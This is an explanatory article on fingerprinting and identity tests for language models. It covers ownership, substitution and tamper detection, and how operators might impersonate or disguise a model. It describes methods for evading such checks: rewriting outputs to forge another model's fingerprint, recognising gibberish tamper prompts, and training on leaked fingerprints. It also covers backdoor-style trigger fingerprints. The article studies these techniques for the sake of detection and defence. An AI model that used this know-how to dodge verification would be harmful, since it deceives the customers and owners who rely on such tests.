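# Can one language model impersonate another? Identity tests, forgery and the incentives of the operator

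## Models, operators and what it means to impersonate

An identity test for a language model checks whether that model produced a given set of outputs. It relies on a fingerprint, a feature that distinguishes one model from others, such as a habit of phrasing or a tendency to favor certain numbers when asked for a random one. People run these tests to find out whether a rival has copied a model, whether a paid service runs the model it advertises, or whether someone has changed a model since it was approved. Impersonation, also called spoofing in the technical literature, is an attempt to defeat such a test by making one model's outputs pass as those of a specific other model.

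### From probabilities to text

A large language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a text of n tokens as the product of these steps:

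p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A model defines a probability distribution over replies to each prompt, and any single reply is one draw from it. Two unrelated models can give the same answer to one question, so a tester has to look at how often each answer comes up. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) gives models trivial one-word prompts, such as a request for a random number between 1 and 100, and uses the spread of answers as the fingerprint.

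*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) follows a strict definition under which two services are equivalent only if they produce the same distribution of responses to every prompt. No tester can try every prompt, so an impersonator can fall well short of this definition and still pass if its outputs are close enough, by the tester's measure, on the prompts the tester sends.

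Several settings come between the model's probabilities and the text that a user reads. One is temperature, which controls how adventurous the choice of token is. The model gives each token i a raw score zᵢ, and at temperature T the probability of picking that token is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the first token 67% of the time. At 0.5 that rises to 87%, and at 2 it falls to 51%. The weights are identical in all three cases, but someone who counted words in the outputs might think they came from different models.

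The system prompt is a second such setting. The operator places this text ahead of the user's message, usually out of the user's sight, for instance to make the model answer briefly and only about banking. Because each probability depends on all the preceding text, a system prompt can shift everything that follows. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) groups it with the sampling settings and with application layers, such as software that looks up documents and pastes them into the prompt. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) reports that safety filters and context length can also disturb a behavioural fingerprint. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that a model continuing a conversation begun by another model picks up that model's fingerprint, because it imitates the style of the earlier turns.

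Some variation in a model's output is an unintended effect of how operators run it. They process many users' requests together in batches and spread them over different chips, and both practices slightly change the probabilities the model computes. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the probabilities it returned fluctuated around an average.

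Asking a model to identify itself is simple but unreliable. Pasquini and colleagues collected cases in which models named the wrong product or company. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, and openchat_3.5 answered that it was ChatGPT. A model generates its answer to "which model are you?" token by token, like any other text, and an operator can dictate that answer with one line in the system prompt.

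### Developers, operators and users

A model's developer trains it, its operator runs it to answer queries, and its users send those queries. OpenAI both develops and operates the models behind ChatGPT, but the developer and operator are often different parties. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers set by training), the model is called open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware can download it and become an operator. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets others use the model only through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

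Many users buy access to models through intermediaries rather than from the developer or a single known operator. OpenRouter, a widely used gateway, passes requests on to more than 60 providers offering over 500 models. Bruckner describes "opaque serving chains" of aggregators, resellers and inference providers, in which the customer has no technical way to confirm which model answers. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists the provider, the aggregator, the relay and a compromised router among the parties that could swap one model for another under the same name. The user sees only the model name supplied by the last party in the chain.

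### What a tester can see

A tester is in the strongest position with white-box access, which means having the models' weights and being able to compare them directly. A tester with black-box access can only send prompts and read replies. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a significant gap in performance between the two and attributes it to the stable and unique values of a model's weights. A suspicious customer or rival rarely gets white-box access, since the party under suspicion holds the weights.

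Access to log-probabilities falls between these two. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens, and some APIs return them for the few most likely tokens alongside the text. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a test that uses these values where the API returns them and otherwise estimates the probabilities by sampling the same prompt repeatedly and counting the results. Sampling takes far more queries. For a token that comes up half the time, a hundred samples still leave a standard error of five percentage points, and halving that error takes four hundred samples.

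This middle level of access has been shrinking for the best-known closed models. Hsiao (2026) traced the change by release in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*. Anthropic's Claude models have never returned log-probabilities. Google's Gemini returned them at version 2.5 Pro but stopped from 3.0 Pro onwards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned them for the top 20 tokens, whereas GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most 5, and only in some configurations. In *Using GPT-6*, a guide for programmers, OpenAI tells them to drop both the temperature setting and the request for log-probabilities unless they switch off the model's reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra does not allow. A tester of that model therefore sees only text and cannot set the temperature. Access varies elsewhere. Of the OpenRouter endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach, 23% returned log-probabilities, including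 many that served open-weight models.

Wang and colleagues tested models outside chat, as coding agents, which edit files and run programs on the user's own machine. In this setting, the tester can also record which files the model inspects, whether it checks its changes, and how it recovers when a command fails.

### Derived models and distilled ones

Fine-tuning changes an existing model's weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A cheaper variant, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, the adapter might be the product of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix, which together hold about 65,000. Operators who could never afford to train a model from scratch can afford to train an adapter.

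The protected model is the one whose identity or ownership is in question, and a derived model is one made from its weights. People usually make derived models by fine-tuning, by pruning, which deletes some of the weights, or by merging, which blends the weights of several models. Xu and colleagues recount a 2024 case in which the Llama3-V team released a model derived from another group's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper attribution, and withdrew it after public scrutiny. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a large model to the sharing site Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive later confirmed that it was one of the company's internal models and that an employee of a partner firm had leaked it.

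Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, which transfers behaviour without transferring weights. A single product can combine derivation and distillation. For example, an operator might fine-tune open-weight model A on the outputs of closed model B. The result is derived from A and distilled from B. It has none of B's weights but may write much like B, and models of this sort cause most of the difficulty in testing for impersonation.

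### Two kinds of error

*Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) defines a black-box identity test. The auditor draws n prompts, sends them to the service and applies a rule to the responses that returns 1 for a match with the claimed model and 0 otherwise. The query budget n stays small because the auditor pays for every query.

If a match counts as the positive result, a false positive is a match with a model that is absent, and a false negative is a failure to recognise a model that is present. Most tests compute a similarity score and report a match above some threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

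How much an error rate matters depends on how rare true matches are. If a developer tests 1,000 models on a sharing site, 10 of which are derived from its own, a test that errs 5% of the time in each direction will correctly match nine or ten of them. It will also match about 50 of the 990 unrelated models, so roughly five out of every six accusations would be wrong.

Published error rates can also flatter a test. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) examined a method that compares how many tokens different services count in the same prompt. The method was perfect on the data used to develop it. On pairs of services that the researchers had held back, it could take a usable measurement for only half, and among the usable pairs it detected half of the true matches. Honest operators can suffer from such failures too. Tian found that active probes, when calibrated on fresh conversations,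 flagged honest models in long conversations as substitutes at rates of up to 100%. These are false negatives in the sense above, since the right model was there and the test failed to recognise it. (Auditors who look for substitution often treat the alarm as the positive result, and for them the two names swap.)

None of these mistakes required cheating. Zhang and colleagues point out that fingerprinting assumes operators do not manipulate their models to influence the outcome. An operator who does can cause either error on purpose.

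### Impersonation and disguise

Disguise, or evasion, means making a model's outputs stop matching its own identity, whatever they match instead. Impersonation means making them match a particular other model. Suppose a test attributes any text to one of four models, Alder, Birch, Cedar or Dogwood, and an operator runs Alder. The operator passes every reply through a rewriter that scrambles the style so thoroughly that the test is in effect picking a model at random. The test will pick a model other than Alder three times out of four, so the rewriter succeeds as a disguise 75% of the time. It succeeds as an impersonation of Birch 25% of the time. With twenty models instead of four, those rates would be 95% and 5%.

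Every successful impersonation is also a successful disguise, but a disguise need not resemble any particular model. An operator can scramble a model's outputs without knowing anything about other models. To pass reliably as Birch, the operator has to learn what Birch's outputs look like and reproduce the features that the test measures. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports separate rates for disguise and impersonation. Its method moved 85.7% of texts off the source label but only 60.8% onto the intended one. In one example, a GPT summary rewritten to resemble Gemini was labelled as Grok, so it counted as a disguise but not as an impersonation.

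The gap widens when a test can be inconclusive. Wang and colleagues allow three verdicts on an operator's claim: the evidence supports it, contradicts it, or leaves the model unknown. A scrambled text would probably be judged unknown. That might well satisfy someone hiding a stolen model, but it is of little use to a seller who has promised customers a particular model.

Whether an operator wants its model to match another depends on what a match would cost or earn. Suppose a test wrongly matches two operators' models to Birch, when neither runs Birch or anything derived from it. The first operator is a small company that trained its own model from scratch. The match amounts to an accusation of theft, and the company could face a lawsuit and lose customers. The second claims to sell access to Birch and charges Birch's price, but runs a cheaper model and keeps the difference. Unlike the first,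 it has no reason to dispute the match, which gives its customers evidence that they are getting what they paid for.

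## Ownership, substitution and tampering are different questions

The small company in that example faces an ownership test, which checks whether it made its model from Birch's weights. The reseller faces a substitution test, which checks whether its service runs the model it advertises. A tamper test is for someone who has approved a particular model and wants to know whether it has changed at all since. For example, a hospital might spend months checking a model and then upload it to a cloud provider. The provider could compress the model to save money, or an attacker could add hidden behaviour to it.

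Ownership, substitution and tamper tests share many techniques, but their correct verdicts differ. *RESF* (Hu, Bai et al., 2025) describes ownership work as "lineage verification" and tamper detection as a search for unauthorized modifications to one deployed model. In the table below, a match means "derived" in an ownership test, "as advertised" in a substitution test and "unchanged" in a tamper test.

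| | Ownership test | Substitution test | Tamper test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Did someone make this model from the protected model's weights? | Does the service run the model it advertises? | Has anyone changed the model since its approval? |
| Changes to ignore | Fine-tuning, pruning, merging, compression, new system prompts and sampling settings | Random sampling, hardware differences and anything the seller disclosed | Random sampling and ordinary changes of temperature |
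| Differences to catch | Independent training, however similar the writing | Any other model, including a smaller one from the same family | Any change to the weights |
| Cost of a false match | An innocent developer faces an accusation of copying | Customers pay for a model they are not getting | A compressed or sabotaged model stays in use |
| Cost of a missed match | A copier escapes notice | An honest seller loses customers | The owner withdraws a sound model |
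| Verdict the operator wants | No match | Match | Match |

Which changes a substitution test should catch depends on what the seller promised. Under the strict definition of equivalence that Chauvin and colleagues use, any compression that shifts the model's responses would count as a substitution. A customer who paid full price for "Birch" might object to a compressed copy, but one who bought "Birch, compressed" would have no complaint.

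An ownership match alone does not establish wrongdoing, because many licences allow fine-tuning. The developer still has to show that the operator broke the terms. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, count the protected model and anything made from it as positives, including fine-tuned, pruned and compressed versions. They count independently trained models as negatives, even those with similar architectures, public training data and benchmark scores. The correct ownership verdict for a model that is only distilled from Birch is therefore no match.

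### Why one threshold cannot serve both tests

Write s(f, g) for the similarity score between the protected model f and a suspect g, and τ for the threshold at which a test reports a match. Let f′ be a fine-tuned descendant of f. A correct ownership test needs

s(f, f′) ≥ τ

and a correct tamper test needs

s(f, f′) < τ

No value of τ satisfies both conditions.

Keeping the score and using two thresholds, a low one for ownership and a high one for tampering, would work only if intact copies always scored highest, descendants came next and unrelated models came last. In *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that scores from their own ownership test do not always fall in that order. They ran each suspect's text through the protected model and several unrelated reference models, and recorded the probability that each model gave to every token.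 The suspect's score was how closely its own probabilities tracked the protected model's, minus how closely they tracked those of the nearest reference model.

On this measure, the protected model scored 0.421. A quantised copy, which stores the same weights at lower precision, scored 0.410. A fine-tuned copy scored 0.363, a merged one 0.113 and an independent model 0.087. The protected model scored 0.394 when its weights were left unchanged but software looked up documents and added them to the prompt.

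An ownership threshold of 0.2 would accept the quantised and fine-tuned copies but miss the merged one. No tamper threshold works, because any threshold high enough to catch the quantised copy (above 0.410) would also reject the document-lookup version, whose weights nobody had changed. These figures come from a single protected model, but there is no reason to expect the problem to be limited to that model, since the contents of the prompt can affect a model's text more than a small change to its weights does.

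Designers therefore choose different prompts for different tests. Suppose someone changes a model's weights from θ to θ + Δ. To a first approximation, the log-probability of answer y to prompt x changes by

log p(y | x; θ + Δ) − log p(y | x; θ) ≈ g(x, y) · Δ

where g(x, y), the gradient, lists how strongly that log-probability responds to each weight. For an ownership test, designers want prompts where this product stays close to zero under the changes a copier is likely to make. For a tamper test, they want prompts where the gradient is so large that almost any change shows up in the answer.

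### Robust fingerprints

A robust fingerprint survives modification of the model. A developer can insert one by training the model to give a secret reply, called a key, to a secret prompt. The developer later sends that prompt to suspect services. Security researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor.

Schemes differ in how many of these prompts they use. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) compares two earlier ones. Instructional Fingerprinting has eight prompts, all random strings, that share one key. Scalable Fingerprinting has 1,024 pairs, each with an unusual reply to an ordinary question, such as "Deutsch" when the question is about Germany's official language. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) argues that having many fingerprints reduces false accusations, gives some protection if fingerprints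 leak, and helps against users who collude to avoid detection.

Requiring several matches reduces false accusations. Suppose an unrelated model gives the expected reply to any one secret prompt 2% of the time. A developer who relies on a single prompt would wrongly accuse one in fifty unrelated models. If the developer sends ten prompts and requires at least five expected replies, the chance of a false accusation falls below one in a million, provided the matches are independent.

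Other designs aim at particular weaknesses. *UTF* (Cai, Yu and colleagues) builds its pairs from under-trained tokens, which are vocabulary entries the model never fully learned. *MergePrint* (Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues) presents a fingerprint designed to survive merging. All backdoor schemes require the developer to insert the fingerprint before releasing the model, so they cannot help with a model already in circulation.

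Tsai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RAFP*, avoid this limitation by searching for fingerprints that the model already has. They look for extremely improbable prompts, such as strings of unrelated word fragments in several alphabets, record the model's reply to each, and adjust the prompt until the model gives that reply reliably. Fine-tuning uses ordinary text, so it should have little effect on how the model responds to such strings.

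The researchers support this with a bound. If a developer fine-tunes on n examples, of which a share ρ are as rare as the fingerprint, then with probability at least 1 − δ the log-probability of the fingerprint reply changes by no more than about

ηL² [ρ + (1 − ρ)√(2 ln(2/δ)/n)]

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and L is an upper limit on the size of the gradients. With 10,000 examples, one in a thousand of them rare, and δ at 5%, the bracket comes to about 0.028, so the change is at most 3% of what it could be if every example pushed directly on the fingerprint. But the bound covers only one training step, and fine-tuning usually takes many. The proof also assumes that the effects of ordinary examples on the fingerprint average out to roughly zero. The bound therefore helps explain why these fingerprints tend to last, but doesn't guarantee that they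 will. In the researchers' own comparison, about 100% of their fingerprints survived common modifications, against about 50% for Instructional Fingerprinting.

Wu and colleagues use multiple-choice questions to avoid having to compare free text. For each question, they pick an answer that the protected model would be unlikely to give, then search for an addition to the prompt that makes the model choose it. A suspect model that picks the same unlikely answers on enough questions is judged to be derived from the protected model. They report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen derived model scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their method averaged 0.986 across four model families. TRAP, an older method that searches for prompts to identify one exact model, averaged 0.793 because its prompts often stop working after fine-tuning or quantisation.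 Wu and colleagues also found that very strong additions began to sway unrelated models, which would lead to false accusations.

A tester with white-box access can use the weights themselves. Comparing them number by number is unreliable, because a copier can rearrange a model's internal units without changing anything it outputs. Suppose the model multiplies two weight matrices A and B. If P is a matrix that reorders columns, the copier can store AP and PᵀB instead. Both look different from the originals, but their product is

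(AP)(PᵀB) = AB

since PPᵀ is the identity matrix. A weight invariant is a quantity such as AB that stays the same under this kind of rearrangement.

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that fingerprints based on weights can still fail after heavy pruning or very long fine-tuning. It instead feeds the same 200 questions to both models and compare their internal activations, the numbers that each layer computes. The similarity score measures whether questions that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other. Reordering or uniformly rescaling the units does not change the score. With Llama-2-7B as the protected model, derived models had an average similarity of 0.96 and unrelated models 0.24. That gap leaves plenty of room for a threshold, but an operator accused of copying is unlikely to hand over the activations.

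### Fragile fingerprints

A fragile fingerprint breaks at the smallest change, which is what a tamper test needs. The approach began with image classifiers. In 2019, He, Zhang and Lee, in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, considered a customer who uploads a classifier to the cloud and later wants to confirm that the provider still runs it unaltered. They defined the sensitivity of an input v as

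S(v) = ‖∂f(W, v)/∂W‖²

where f is the classifier's output, W is its weights, and the double bars measure the overall size of the gradient. Before uploading the model, the customer takes ordinary images and alters them slightly to make S as large as possible. The customer records the correct model's label for each altered image, and any different label later on reveals a change.

When the researchers compressed a classifier to a quarter of its size and retrained it to keep its accuracy, a single altered image failed to reveal the change 48.93% of the time. The failure rate fell to 0.83% with five images and 0.04% with eight. An image gives no information about parts of the network that it leaves inactive, so the researchers chose sets of images that together activated as many units as possible. The test produced no false alarms, because an intact classifier always gives the same label to the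 same image.

Language models lack that property, since an intact model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Hu and colleagues adapted the 2019 method by treating the most likely token as the label. The adapted method raised false alarms on intact models and detected only 15% of the backdoored copies they had made by fine-tuning a small Qwen model.

*ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to language models. The owner still prepares the fingerprints with full access to the weights, and a trusted third party distributes them to users. For each prompt, the owner records the 50 tokens that the intact model is most likely to produce first. A user then sends the prompt to the service, and the test reports tampering if the first token of the reply is not on the list. Random choices among the listed tokens therefore don't count as tampering.

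Computing S over billions of weights is slow, so Bai and colleagues use a faster method to search for sensitive prompts. A language model calculates its token scores by multiplying a list of numbers h, the output of its second-to-last layer, by a final matrix of weights. If one weight in that matrix changes by ε, the corresponding score changes by ε times an entry of h, so prompts that make h large make the output sensitive to the final layer. They prove, under assumptions they say hold almost everywhere in practice, that sensitivity to one layer rises with sensitivity to the others. They therefore search for prompts that maximise the size of h, which took about 70% less time than working with the gradients of all layers.

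They tested the method on five open-weight models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights. For models compressed to 8 bits per weight, a single prompt revealed the change between 43.4% and 66.2% of the time, depending on the model. Five prompts revealed it at least 99.2% of the time. Part of this gain comes simply from having more attempts. If each prompt independently caught 43.4% of changes, five would catch

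1 − (1 − 0.434)⁵ ≈ 94%

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the measured rate was 99.4%. The difference probably comes from how the researchers select prompts. They choose ones that produce very different values of h, so that one prompt is likely to catch what another misses.

False alarms depended on the service's sampling settings. There were none when the service sampled from the 50 most likely tokens. When an intact model sampled from the top 100, a single prompt raised a false alarm 11.2% of the time and a set of five prompts did so 2.8% of the time. The lower rate for five is surprising, since one stray token triggers the alarm and five prompts give more chances for it.

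Hu and colleagues deal with sampling settings more directly. They treat tamper detection as a choice between two hypotheses, that the weights are still θ or that they have become θ + Δ, and they work out what a change of temperature alone could do. If the intact model gives token i a probability pᵢ at one temperature, then at another temperature the probability is

qᵢ = pᵢ^β / Σⱼ pⱼ^β

where β is the old temperature divided by the new one. Suppose the intact model starts its reply with "Yes" 60% of the time, "Sure" 30% and "No" 10%. Halving the temperature makes β equal to 2 and changes these figures to about 78%, 20% and 2%. No temperature can make "Sure" more common than "Yes". If a service gives "Sure" most often over many attempts, something other than the temperature has changed.

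Their test sends each prompt up to 100 times and finds the β that best fits the replies. It reports tampering if that fit is poor or if a token from outside the recorded list appears too early. It detected between 38% and 82% of 8-bit copies with one prompt, and at least 97% with five. It wrongly flagged intact models at most 1.5% of the time at the recorded temperature and about 2% of the time at a higher one. Controlling false alarms this way takes many more queries than checking a single token. The formula also covers only temperature. A new system prompt could change the replies in ways that no β would fit, so the owner and the provider would probably need to agree in advance on how the provider will run the model.

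An operator can try to pass a tamper test in two main ways. The first is to recognise the test prompts and answer them with the original model. The most sensitive prompts are easy to spot because they are gibberish. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model, and Bai and colleagues found an average of about 5.6 million for their prompts, compared with 20 for ordinary text of the same length. When they forced the prompts to stay closer to natural language, perplexity fell to 66, but the detection rate with five prompts fell to 93.4%.

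The second way is to train the altered model to give the expected answers, which requires knowing the prompts. Bai and colleagues simulated an attacker who had obtained half of the fingerprints for a small Qwen model. Single prompts from the leaked half eventually stopped revealing the change, but prompts the attacker had not seen remained nearly as effective as before.

### One quantised copy, three verdicts

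Suppose Birch's developer licenses the model to a hosting company. Birch has 8 billion weights and takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The company stores each weight in 8 bits instead, which halves the memory and makes the service cheaper to run. In a simple version, the company rounds each weight to the nearest of 256 evenly spaced values. If the values are 0.01 apart, a weight of 0.4237 becomes 0.42. Most replies stay the same, because these small errors rarely change which token the model chooses unless the top two are almost tied.

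An ownership test should report a match, because the company made its copy from Birch's weights. Existing methods handle this case well. When Zhang and colleagues tested REEF on derived models, a 4-bit copy of Llama-2-7B kept a similarity above 0.8 to the original. An 8-bit copy involves less rounding and should be easier to recognise. The company has a licence, so a match does not show that it did anything wrong.

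The correct tamper verdict is "no match", because the company changed nearly every weight, even if only slightly. The tests by Bai and Hu would very likely detect the change with five prompts. If the hospital from the start of this section relied on an ownership test instead, it would get a match and never learn that its provider had compressed the model. It would probably get the same match if someone had fine-tuned a backdoor into the model. Using a tamper test to hunt for stolen copies would be just as serious a mistake, because the developer would get "no match" for every copy that a thief had compressed or fine-tuned.

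The substitution verdict depends on how the company describes its service. The correct verdict is a match if the company advertises "Birch, 8-bit", but no match if it advertises the original at full precision. A tester can compare the service with whichever version the company advertises, either an 8-bit copy of Birch or the 16-bit original. Checking both descriptions requires access to both versions, which is easy to arrange for an open-weight model and usually impossible for a closed one.

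### Identification tools on an ownership question

Yang and colleagues also tested how well identification tools detect a model's descendants. They included LLMmap, which recognises models from their replies to a few chosen prompts, and Model Equality Testing, which checks whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution. They compared both with Token-Level Probability Fingerprinting (TOPF), their own method for testing ownership.

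TOPF sends the suspect model 20 ordinary prompts, such as maths problems and programming tasks. The owner runs the replies through the protected model and three unrelated reference models, and a small neural network turns the resulting token probabilities into a fingerprint. The score is high if this fingerprint is close to the protected model's and further from those of the reference models. The owner needs only text from the suspect but must have the protected model's weights, so a customer of a closed model could not run the test.

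The study used six protected models, three of which write out their reasoning before answering. The suspect models included publicly available versions that other people had fine-tuned, merged or quantised, along with unmodified models running under new system prompts or with document lookup. Each cell below gives the AUC, followed by the share of derived models that the method recognised at a threshold that allowed 3% false accusations.

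| Protected model | LLMmap | Model Equality Testing | TOPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.924 / 76% | 0.695 / 33% | 0.946 / 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.602 / 39% | 0.676 / 35% | 0.961 / 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.818 / 51% | 0.686 / 37% | 0.987 / 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.507 / 41% | 0.714 / 43% | 0.822 / 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.692 / 43% | 0.684 / 37% | 1.000 / 100% |
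| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.673 / 41% | 0.696 / 39% | 0.985 / 87% |

For most of these models, the two identification tools missed more than half of the descendants. When the researchers fixed a threshold in advance and counted both correct positive and correct negative verdicts, Model Equality Testing was right 32% to 58% of the time, LLMmap 41% to 85%, and TOPF 82% to 96%.

Model Equality Testing is designed to detect differences between distributions, and a fine-tuned model has a different distribution from its parent, so these results do not make it a bad test. A breakdown for the DeepSeek model supports this reading. Model Equality Testing had an AUC of 0.910 when only the surroundings had changed, such as the system prompt, and 0.643 when the weights had. On a quantised copy its AUC was 0.457, slightly worse than chance, while LLMmap's was 0.857 and TOPF's was 1.000. These last three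 figures depend on the only quantised copy of that model the study lists.

Merging reversed the ranking. On the one merged descendant of the DeepSeek model, TOPF's AUC was 0.114 and LLMmap's was 0.057, so nearly all unrelated models looked more like the original than its descendant did. Model Equality Testing reached 0.957. TOPF also scored lower than TRAP on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.822 against 0.875). Yang and colleagues recommend treating a match as "supporting technical evidence rather than definitive proof", because a false match would mean accusing a developer who had copied nothing.

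The study did not test distillation, in which a developer trains an unrelated model on the protected model's outputs. TOPF's score rises when a suspect's text has token probabilities typical of the protected model, and distillation pushes text in that direction. The high scores in the table therefore don't show how often TOPF would wrongly report a distilled model as a descendant.

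## How identity tests compare output statistics

LLMmap and Model Equality Testing often missed fine-tuned descendants in that comparison, but they were built for other tasks. LLMmap picks a model's name from a list, so it needs labelled replies from every model on the list. Model Equality Testing checks whether a service's replies come from the same distribution as those of the model the operator claims to run, so it needs reference replies only from that model. Most black-box identity tests take one of these two approaches.

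### Chosen questions and a trained classifier

LLMmap sends eight fixed prompts and passes the replies to a classifier. A useful prompt gets different replies from different models, but similar replies from one model under different system prompts and sampling settings. Pasquini and colleagues express this with a distance d between replies. For a prompt q, two models v and v′, and two configurations s and s′, they want

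E[d(v(q), v′(q))] to be large and E[d(s(v(q)), s′(v(q)))] to be small.

They gathered about 50 promising prompts, some handwritten and some generated by ChatGPT, and searched for the combination that worked best instead of optimising these quantities directly. One of the eight chosen prompts is a question about who created the model. The answer is often false, but a consistent false answer identifies a model as well as a true one. Requests for dangerous instructions also work well, because the wording of refusals differs between models and a system prompt rarely changes it. Other prompts mix several languages to test which one the model replies in.

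The researchers trained the classifier on simulated applications. They ran each of 42 models under 75 configurations, varying the temperature, the system prompt and whether software added documents to the prompt. They then tested the classifier on system prompts and templates that were not in the training data. It identified the right model 95.3% of the time with all eight prompts and about 90% of the time with three, compared with 2.4% for guessing. The classifier was least accurate on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, mainly because it confused that model with its fine-tuned versions.

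This classifier always picks one of its 42 names, even for a model that is not on the list, so an unlisted model can match a listed one without anyone trying to imitate it. A second version of LLMmap reduces the problem by converting the replies into a list of 384 numbers and finding the closest entry in a database. Anyone can add a new model to the database without retraining. LLMmap recognised models left out of training 81.2% of the time once their entries were added. A further check for models with no entry was right about 82% of the time.

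*Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran this second version on 22 suspect models and ranked the candidate parents of each. LLMmap put the right parent first for 5 of them and in the top three for 11. Parentage is a question of ownership, so these results support Yang and colleagues' findings about descendants but provide little evidence of how well LLMmap identifies unmodified models.

### Classifiers of writing habits

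Identity tests can work without special prompts. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) used responses to ordinary requests to train a classifier that identifies which of five models wrote a single response: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 responses from each model, using 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A tester needs only one response from the suspect service, but must first collect tens of thousands from the candidate models.

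Most of the signal comes from word choice, since accuracy barely fell when the researchers shuffled the words of each response into random order. The first token alone gave about 50% accuracy. Formatting matters less. When the researchers told four open-weight models to write plain text without lists or bold type, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.4%. The classifier could barely detect sampling settings. It told two sampling methods apart at most 59.6% of the time when the model was the same, which helps a tester who doesn't know the operator's settings.

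Related models are harder to separate. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. Between the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions alone, it was 63.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. This matters because a seller looking for a cheaper substitute would probably choose a model from the same family.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach on quantised copies of four open-weight models. They trained classifiers to tell two 8-bit versions of each model from the original, again with 10,000 responses per version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than chance.

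### Sequences of random numbers

When asked to choose a number at random, language models favor some numbers over others, and these preferences differ between models. Bruckner's one-word test uses these differences to tell models apart. He probed 165 models and compared how often they gave each answer, using a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence. At the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates were equal, both were 10.6% with about 120 queries and 7.3% with his full set of prompts.

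In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked language models, in Chinese, Japanese or English, to list 294 integers between 1 and 355 in a single reply, choosing by instinct and without tools. They gathered 5,036 such sequences from 51 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. One part of their classifier computes 944 statistics from each sequence, such as how often each integer and each final digit appears. Another part analyzes how each integer relates to those before it.

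The classifier named the right model 92.72% of the time from one sequence, 96.06% from two and 97.12% from four. The 944 statistics alone gave 91.27%, so order adds little to frequency here, much as word order added little for Sun and colleagues. The first 32 integers of a sequence gave only 50.26%, so length matters a great deal. With one sequence, about a third of the mistakes confused models from different developers, but with four or more, every mistake was between models from the same developer.

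These results, like those of the main version of LLMmap, come from a closed list of models. Meng and colleagues also did not control the system prompts or reasoning settings of the services they queried, so some of the accuracy could come from how a service ran a model when they collected its answers. Nobody yet knows how well the fingerprint carries over to a different service.

### Comparing two sets of replies

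The test in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) doesn't need a list of candidate models. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the claimed model, then tests whether both sets of replies could have come from the same distribution. If the model is open-weight, the tester can run the trusted copy themselves. To check whether a closed service has changed, the tester can compare its current replies with ones saved earlier.

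The comparison relies on the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. If x and x′ are two replies from the trusted copy, y and y′ are two from the service, and k measures the similarity of a pair, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

The value is high when replies from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble replies from the other source. The researchers define k as the number of positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose the trusted copy replies "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the service replies "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". The two replies from each source match in two positions, while a reply from one source matches a reply from the other in 0.5 positions on average. The estimate is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.

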